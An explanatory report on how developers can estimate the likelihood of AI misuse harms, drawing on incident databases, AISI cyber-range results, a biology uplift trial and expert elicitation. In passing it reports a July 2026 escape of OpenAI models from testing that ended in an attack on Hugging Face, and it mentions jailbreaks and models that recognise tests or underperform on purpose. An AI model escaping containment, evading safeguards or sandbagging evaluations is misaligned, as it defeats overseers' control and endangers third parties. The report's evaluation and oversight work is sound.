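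### Counting AI incidents

Public databases collect AI incidents of every kind. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on news reports. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) analysed the OECD's data from January 2018 to October 2024. The monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024.

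The 25-fold rise in incidents over those years does not measure how much more dangerous AI became. The count covers all kinds of AI, not only general-purpose models, and includes hazards that had not yet harmed anyone. It is also not adjusted for the amount of AI use in each period. If use grew 50-fold while incidents grew 25-fold, the rate of incidents per use halved. Journalists also became much more interested in AI, which would raise a count based on news even if nothing else changed.

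Many incidents never enter a database. A company may not notice an attack, or may keep quiet about it, and investigators often cannot tell whether the attacker used a model. A deceptive email, for example, looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Even when AI use is certain, the attack might have succeeded without it. Missed cases make incident counts understate AI's involvement, while cases where AI made no difference make them overstate the added risk, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

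Authorities can distort the record further by how they respond to reports. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a supervisor that receives more reports than it can handle, mostly from ordinary users and a few from experts. Handling the highest-priority reports first reduced severe risks more effectively, but could neglect problems that ordinary users noticed. Those users might then stop reporting, which would make their problems seem rarer. The researchers chose the simulation's parameters, so it shows how such a distortion could arise but not how large it is in practice.

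Mandatory reporting should fill some of the gaps. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that these reports will expose weak evaluations and help correct baselines over time. He notes that the Commission's draft guidance seeks alignment with the OECD's monitor, which would make European counts easier to compare with others. Calculating incident rates from the reports will still require a denominator, such as total use.

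### One escape from an unknown number of tests

The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models, which ended in the attack on Hugging Face, should change likelihood estimates because the scenario has now happened. Any assessment that treated such an escape as practically impossible was wrong, and any that relied on the isolation of test environments needs review.

How far the estimate should move depends on how many comparable tests ended without an escape. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that escapes happen once in 10,000 such tests and a 10% chance that they happen once in 100. If she learns of one escape in 100 tests, her confidence in the higher rate should rise from 10% to about 81%. If she learns of one escape in 10,000 tests, it should fall almost to zero, because the higher rate would have produced about 100 escapes. An outsider who doesn't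 know the number of tests therefore can't tell whether the incident should raise or lower their estimate of how often escapes happen.

It is also hard to decide which cases are comparable. The models under test were less inclined to refuse hacking requests, so ordinary use of the public version belongs in a different reference class, and later tests in a repaired environment might too. The analyst also has to decide whether several models that escape together count as one event or several. A list of known escapes includes only those that a company detected and disclosed, so comparing companies by the length of their lists is risky because the most open company may look the worst.

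### Monitoring after release

Developers can supply some of the missing denominators because they can see how people use the models they host. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires them to keep gathering information after release about a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects, to determine whether a risk they accepted has become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of public forums and known malware for signs of use, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. A developer that builds its own products on the model must also monitor it there.

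The AI Office discussed the analysis of real-world use with signatories of the Code on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of their taskforce on applying it. According to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, the Office explained how this analysis can support monitoring, inform the assessment of systemic risk and complement pre-release tests. CADE mentions no new duty or required method. The Office's August requests for information also covered monitoring. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates these requests to 24 August instead of 29 August.

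Usage data can yield a rate per conversation, which no incident database can provide. For example, Cebrian and colleagues tested their simulation on WildChat, a collection of just over a million ChatGPT conversations. More than 150,000 of these, or roughly 15%, contained toxic content. This rate measures offensive text, not harm, and applies only to the people whose conversations are in the collection.

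Rare and serious misuse is much harder to measure this way. Suppose 100 of a billion conversations are real attempts to plan an attack, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations. It will flag 90 real attempts and about 100,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. A developer therefore cannot estimate the number of attempts from the number of flags until reviewers have checked at least a sample. It also cannot see what users do after a conversation ends, or how people use a model on their own computers once it has published the model for anyone to download.

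### When attackers and defenders adapt

Criminals and defenders respond to each other, so past trends in misuse may not continue. In June 2023, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to make "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, harder to carry out. Cebrian and colleagues looked at more than 1,400 such prompts, collected from online communities between December 2022 and December 2023, and describe a decline after the update, following an earlier upward trend. A forecast based on the spring of 2023 would have been too high by the autumn. Some of the decline could be due to users who stopped sharing their prompts in public, in which case the visible rate fell further than the real one.

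Old evidence can also understate the risk as models and attacks change. Rodriguez and colleagues expect AI to alter the cost of each stage of an attack and attackers to adapt their methods, so they plan to keep revising their set of typical attacks, much as statisticians revise the basket of goods used to measure inflation. In March 2025, they concluded that the model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. By September 2026, OpenAI had announced a model at the highest level of its cybersecurity scale.

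The 30-year calculation also becomes unreliable if the yearly probability changes. Suppose the probability of an attack was 1% a year for 27 years, then jumped to 20% for the last three, when capable models became available. The chance of seeing no attack in all 30 years would still be about 39%. An analyst who assumed a constant rate would then report an upper limit of 10%, half the true current figure. Using only the last three years would avoid that error, but three years without an attack are compatible with a yearly probability of up to 63%.

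## Evidence on likelihood from model tests and controlled trials

Incident records contain little information about a model that nobody outside the company has used, so Measure 3.2 of the Code also requires developers to test the model itself. These tests can provide good evidence about particular steps in a scenario, but none measures the probability of the harm.

### Three kinds of test

Benchmarks and task-based tests measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, such as multiple-choice questions on virology, with a fixed scoring method. In a task-based test, the model uses tools to reach a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer.

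Red-teaming measures whether determined testers can make a model do things its developer wants to prevent. The testers change their approach when an attempt fails, as a real attacker would. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which work in general and not just for one request. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

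An uplift trial measures what people achieve with the model. Researchers assign participants at random to work with or without it, then compare the two groups. The control group provides a baseline, which the other designs lack.

| Kind of test | Step it could inform in a hospital attack | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or task-based test | The model finds a flaw in the hospital's software | Whether criminals could get the model to do this and use the result |
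| Red-teaming | Criminals obtain attack code despite the safeguards | How many criminals would try that hard |
| Uplift trial | Unskilled criminals break into the network | Whether they would want to, and every step outside the trial |

Uplift trials are slow and expensive. Ziosi and colleagues found that, beyond basic red-teaming, few evaluations have a representative number of participants, and that companies often do too little to investigate how much their models help people in high-risk areas such as hacking.

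Some benchmarks measure propensities instead of capabilities. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes one called AI Luminate, which tests how well a model resists prompts for dangerous or illegal material. It keeps some prompts private so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Vanschoren argues for using both kinds of benchmark, because a highly capable model isn't necessarily dangerous and a less capable one may still help with an attack. The study also recommends red-teaming, because expert attackers may find ways round any fixed set of prompts. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but those for harmful manipulation are at an early stage, so developers have much less evidence about that risk.

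### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They describe the trial as the largest of its kind.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience. After everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Both groups worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

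Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and moving a single success from one group to the other would have reversed it. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without AI, but this difference fell just short of significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

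Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

This trial does not show that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, an effect that would matter a great deal if many people attempted the work. The trial also tested beginners, who may get less from a model than trained biologists do. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

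The trial doesn't demonstrate uplift either. The interval includes zero effect, and the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, those with AI were more likely to grow cells successfully, and the difference was statistically significant. But this analysis leaves out everyone who dropped out, and it is one of several comparisons, any of which could have produced a significant result by chance.

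For a risk assessment, the most useful figure is the interval, applied to the laboratory steps of a scenario. If an analyst thought an unaided beginner had a 5% chance of completing a typical step, the trial would support a range of roughly 4% to 13% with a mid-2025 model. Applying the 1.4 separately to every step would overstate the estimated effect. For the three core tasks, it would multiply the chance of success by almost 2.9, whereas the trial's statistical model gives 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial provides no evidence about obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, because the researchers supplied both.

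The trial is also dated, because participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final weeks and developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The British government's December 2025 summary of AISI's research is less reassuring, reporting that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of their reach. That headline finding gives no effect size or comparison group, so it can't replace the trial's estimate, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer model would have as small an effect. A developer that wants to rely on the trial's 2025 figures needs to run a similar trial with its own model or explain why the old result still applies.

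### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI's "cyber ranges" come closer to testing a whole scenario. Each is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help. One, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which reused AISI's data, describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

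In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and a rival model from OpenAI, and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The last column of the table below gives the exact 95% interval for each success rate, calculated from the number of attempts.

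| Range | Model | Successful attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

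A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in ten attempts less than 3% of the time. If it were 65%, three or fewer successes would be about as rare.

Comparisons between models are uncertain for the same reason. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and the first version in three of ten, but if those nine successes were divided at random between the two sets of attempts, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. Stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial equipment, which no model had done before.

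Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At a rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. At 7%, the chance would still be about 30%. In a real company, failed attempts might alert the security team. The Last Ones has no such team and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

The interval covers only chance differences between attempts under the same conditions. Those conditions made the attack easier because the model already had access to the network and an explicit instruction to attack it. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

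Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the protections in the Zero Energy cyber range, which include software that watches each computer for attacks and a separate workstation for administrators. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in every run except one, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short.

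The range still had nobody watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they had no passwords. Help Net Security explains that the network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so an analyst can't assume that real attacks would succeed less often.

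### Why a capability score is not a likelihood

A cyber range measures a model's skill, which is only one of the things a successful attack depends on.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 criminal groups a year want to take over a hospital's network. One in ten can use a capable model without its safeguards. One in five of those groups gains a first foothold, the model then completes 30% of the takeovers it begins, and defenders fail to stop half of those. The expected number of successful attacks is:

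50 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per year

A range like The Last Ones could inform the 30% figure, but none of the others. If a better model raised that figure to 100%, the expected number would rise to 0.5 a year. If it stayed at 30% but every group could obtain the model, the expected number would rise to 1.5 a year. The figures also affect each other, since a more capable model could help with gaining the first foothold and might attract groups that would not otherwise have tried.

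In AISI's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download were six to ten months behind the leading models in cyber skills. AISI later found narrower gaps, but cautioned that this did not predict whether downloadable models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer that assumes only a few vetted customers will have a given capability may therefore need to revise that assumption within a year.

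Some sceptics argue that Anthropic exaggerated its model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their point that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the view that such a launch would quickly cause a disaster, but it is weak evidence about what either model can do, because safeguards, good defences or a lack of interested attackers could equally explain why no catastrophe followed.

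A score can still help estimate likelihood if the developer has a separate model of how scores relate to the probability of a particular step. Without one, the assessment should report "73% on expert hacking tasks" as a fact about the AI model, not as a 73% chance of a successful attack.

### Tests that understate the model

A model may score poorly because the test failed to bring out its full abilities, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation. Ziosi and colleagues describe tests that gave a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its future users might have. Small changes in prompt wording can also alter the results, and models that recognise they are being tested can distort them.

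AISI's results depend heavily on computing power. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so AISI expects a larger token budget to produce better results. A well-funded attacker could pay for a larger budget. On Zero Energy, a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168, according to Help Net Security, so cost gives little reason to expect attackers to stop early. AISI calls its estimates of the Astra models' abilities "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

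Evaluators sometimes limit a model's performance on purpose. AISI also has a set of shorter hacking tasks, which it uses to track the length of task that models can complete reliably. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results remain comparable over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The figures are therefore suitable for measuring a trend, but a developer that used them as a worst case would underestimate the risk.

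Even with that limit, the set has become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Once models reach the top of the scale, the benchmark can't measure how far beyond it they could go or distinguish between the best of them. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time.

Harder tests can saturate quickly too. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Progress has also outpaced AISI's estimates. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

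A test result is evidence about one version of a model, used with particular tools and a particular budget. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but only the newer one completed Cooling Tower. An assessment based on the older version would have gone out of date without a new product launch.

### What the Code requires of evaluations

Measure 3.2 gives benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples of suitable methods, and lets the developer choose those that fit the model and the risk. Appendix 3 requires the results to be reproducible. It also requires internal validity, meaning that the results reflect the model and not a fault in the test, and external validity, meaning that they hold outside the test conditions. In Zero Energy, the configuration error weakens internal validity and the lack of a security team weakens external validity.

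To avoid under-elicitation, the appendix also requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do, for example by giving it more computing power, better tools or extra training. At a minimum, these methods must match the efforts that attackers in the scenario could make and the conditions in which developers expect people to use the model. Developers must also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose.

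The right amount of testing effort therefore depends on the scenario. If the scenario is about beginners, it is reasonable to run a trial in which beginners write their own prompts. If it is about a state's hackers, the testers need expert help and a large budget, and a model's failure with a simple set-up shows little about what those hackers could do with it.

Readers of an assessment can check this only if the developer describes what it did. AISI recommends that evaluators report each evaluation separately, explain how they brought out the model's capabilities and include estimates of uncertainty. For The Last Ones, "3 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens and no defenders" is far more informative than "30%".

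### Independent evaluators

Developers have an interest in favourable results, so Appendix 3 also requires them to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt. A developer is also exempt if it searched early enough and still cannot find a suitable evaluator, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

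An evaluator can be external without being independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope of the work and might have been able to block publication of bad results. Evaluators who see only a model's outputs may also miss risks that they would find with access to its training data or internal workings, but deeper access makes it harder to protect trade secrets and prevent theft of the model.

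The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, says that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk and skill in testing models, and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July. The scoring system is not final, and the Office says that its views may change as the field develops. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop says that the system does not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

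The Office is considering "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. They might see models used only inside the company, incident records and logs of how staff use the models. This could fill some of the gaps left by a short test before release, but evaluators who spend months alongside a developer's staff may find it harder to stay independent. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. Its questions include whether individual evaluators should rotate, what they should be free to publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings.

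## Evidence on likelihood from expert judgement

Model tests supply only some of the numbers in a scenario. No test measures how many criminal groups can obtain a capable model without its safeguards, and most records of past attacks come from a time when few attackers had such a model. A developer that needs a number like this has to ask people who know the field.

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts for their judgements. The organisers fix the questions in advance, record the experts' reasons and combine the answers by a stated rule. Nuclear engineers have long used this method. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of values for an American assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990. Many elicitation procedures derive from the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In Delphi,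 experts answer alone, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers in further rounds.

### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI uses a modified Delphi procedure, the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Murray and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Each expert studies the risk model and the background evidence, then estimates every value alone and writes down the reasons.
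2. The organisers compare these first estimates and lead a group discussion, mainly about the values on which the experts disagree.
3. Each expert receives a summary of the discussion and makes a second estimate alone. Nobody has to change an answer, and the group doesn't have to agree.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates and show the experts the result for comment.

The separate first estimates record what each expert thought before hearing from a more confident colleague. The discussion can then correct plain mistakes, such as when an expert has misread the question or missed a case that a colleague knows about.

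The expert answers four questions for every value. The answers below are invented and concern the share of hospital takeovers that an attacker's AI model would complete.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What is the lowest plausible value? | 15% |
| What is the highest plausible value? | 60% |
| What is your best guess? | 30% |
| How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest? | 70% |

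This expert sees a 30% chance that the true value lies outside her range. Asking for the two ends of the range first discourages her from choosing one number and adding a little on either side. The last question lets her choose a range that seems natural and then say how confident she is in it, which is easier than working out a 90% range. The range describes her uncertainty about the average, not the variation between attacks. If takeovers nearly always succeed at small clinics and nearly always fail at large hospitals, she could still be sure that the average is close to 50%.

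SaferAI also repeats the questions for about five levels of AI capability to see how each value changes as AI improves. The researchers define each level by the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical model can solve more than nine times out of ten. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a crime group with full access to that model is to develop a certain type of malware. The researchers later multiply the answers and run simulations to estimate the total risk.

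Eliciting expert estimates takes a lot of work. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack but put only one, ransomware against smaller companies, to a human panel. Each expert had to make up to 50 estimates per round, covering ten values at five levels of capability. A single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, even though the researchers skip any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

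Describing the AI model to the experts and asking for the yearly risk directly would be much quicker. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which argues SaferAI's side, says that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, so they might each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. That is a fair worry, but SaferAI warns in its own methodology paper that dividing a scenario into steps can have the same effect. A developer could ask a few experts both ways and see whether the answers agree.

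### A study of AI and biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) is the best-known use of expert judgement on AI and biology. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts (59%) knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that probability would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

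The median expert put the probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The median was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The experts had to assume that the safeguards were in place, so the study is not evidence about how well any particular company's protections work.

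The Institute's 0.3% baseline is a forecast for 2028 given whatever AI the experts expected by then, so it may already include some help from AI. If it does, subtracting it from 1.5% would understate the added risk.

The 1.5% forecast is also easy to misuse because AI has since met its condition. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that when the Institute later surveyed a different sample, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The new question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The second group may have thought the test mattered less, or people may overestimate how much a breakthrough will change their minds. Either way, a developer shouldn't raise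 its estimate fivefold just because a model has passed the test.

Forecasts in the later survey varied widely, which the median does not show. A quarter of the 77 respondents put the probability at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. At the lower rate, one such outbreak would occur every 20,000 years on average, and at the higher rate, one every century.

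### Accuracy about capabilities and about harms

Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do. Most participants in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but it did so within months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects that some people failed to extend existing trends. Others seem to have misjudged whether companies would publish high hacking scores, rather than what AI could do. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was underestimating progress. Developers also forecast when their models will reach a risk tier, and underestimating progress would leave them too little time to prepare safeguards.

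Forecasters erred in the opposite direction when predicting what AI helps people do. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict how many beginners would complete all three core tasks.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster (of 30) | 8% | 16% |
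| Median virologist (of 17) | 30% | 40% |

Chance could explain the forecasting error for the group without AI. If the true success rate had been 12%, there would have been about a 9% chance that five or fewer of the 76 people succeeded. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 27% and 5.2%. The median biosecurity expert came between the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best, but Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

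A panel that estimates risk from a benchmark score must judge both when models will reach that score and how much a model with that score would help a beginner in a laboratory. The panel may predict that models will reach the score later than they do, and then overestimate how much they would help. The two errors might offset each other, but nobody should assume they will.

Forecasts of the harm itself are much harder to check. If 2028 passes without a major outbreak, the result will barely favour a forecaster who said 0.005% over one who said 1%, because they will have given that outcome chances of 99.995% and 99%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports higher probabilities that AI will cause a major harm, such as $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Those forecasts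 can eventually be scored, but too late for any decision about today's models.

Forecasters' accuracy on a related question is only partial evidence of their accuracy on outbreak risk. The 15 people who forecast the laboratory trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the 0.3% for everyone. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a modest change, given that the trial had shown AI to be far less useful than most of them expected. A change this small is reasonable only if beginners' laboratory skills are a small part of the risk, and the forecasts can't establish whether they are.

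### Would an expert notice a wrong number?

SaferAI checked its baseline estimates more directly by giving a cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities to review. The researchers had falsified three of the probabilities and rewritten the reasons for them to match. The expert objected to all three falsified probabilities.

| Step in the attack | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
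|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting confidential files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

This evidence is encouraging but modest. The reviewer knew in advance that the scenario might contain false values, which a reviewer wouldn't normally suspect. Two of his three comments were mild. The published log covers only the altered steps, so it doesn't show whether he objected to any of the nine genuine ones. A reviewer who called everything "a little high" would have caught two of the three altered steps. One expert's agreement with the researchers' original numbers doesn't make those numbers right, and the researchers marked the evidence behind all three steps as weak.

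His suggestion of 60% for the first step may also reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. It lies between the original 50% and the false 85%. But 60% may simply have been his view.

### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels are too slow to estimate thousands of values, so SaferAI also experiments with language models as estimators. The researchers give a model the profile of an expert, such as someone who leads simulated attacks on large companies. The model analyses the benchmark task, proposes a range, criticises its own reasoning and gives a final estimate. The researchers average the final estimates from five profiles.

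In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. They did much worse on quantities such as the number of attackers, which they often estimated lower than the human experts did, by as much as 70%. These gaps carried through to the total, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI model, which makes no sense if that model can do everything the weaker one can.

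Simulated experts match some groups of people better than others. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human groups estimated how much AI would help criminals develop malware, and the simulated experts came close to only one of them. Lorenz and Fritz reran that study with other models, though their check is not fully independent because Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's cyber report. The two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from the group with the higher estimates, and so at least 11.6 points from the other. A panel simulated with Claude Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates. Neither panel matched the human group with the lower estimates, and the study does not show which group was right.

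Lorenz and Fritz also tested the simulated panels on questions with known answers by asking them to predict AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 4 to 6 points on average. However, the panellists' ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predictions can therefore be close on average even when their ranges are much too narrow. These predictions were also about capabilities, so they provide little evidence on whether the same panels can estimate harm.

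Simulated experts that run on the same model should not be counted as separate opinions, even if each has a different profile. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study, different profiles on the same model disagreed by 2.4 points in the first round, compared with 4.8 points for the same profile on different models. After the panellists had seen a summary of each other's answers, the disagreement between profiles fell to 0.5 points, while the disagreement between models fell only to 4.4. A developer that uses simulated experts should at least use several models and keep the first-round answers.

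### Shared mistakes and lost disagreement

Human experts have some of the same weaknesses. SaferAI's panel saw the baseline value before estimating the effect of AI, so an error in the baseline could skew every estimate in the same direction. Withholding the baseline, however, would deprive the experts of useful evidence. Experts also don't always use the information they receive. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

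Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. Their 90% ranges might contain the truth only half the time, for example. Since nobody knows the truth about most of these values, Murray and colleagues looked at whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. An expert who knows that her colleagues disagree has some reason to be less sure. Across the nine experts, the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts allowed for disagreement and others hardly did. But an expert who confidently disagrees with the group is sometimes right, and this test could wrongly count her as overconfident.

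Experts also depend on one another. They read the same reports, and in an elicitation they receive the same briefing. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n equally good experts is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8 independent experts. Adding people barely helps, because the number can never exceed two at that correlation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) used a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts to rate 24 risks. If their errors were correlated to the same degree, even that panel would be worth about two independent experts. It is better to recruit people who rely on different evidence, such as police investigators and insurers as well as security researchers.

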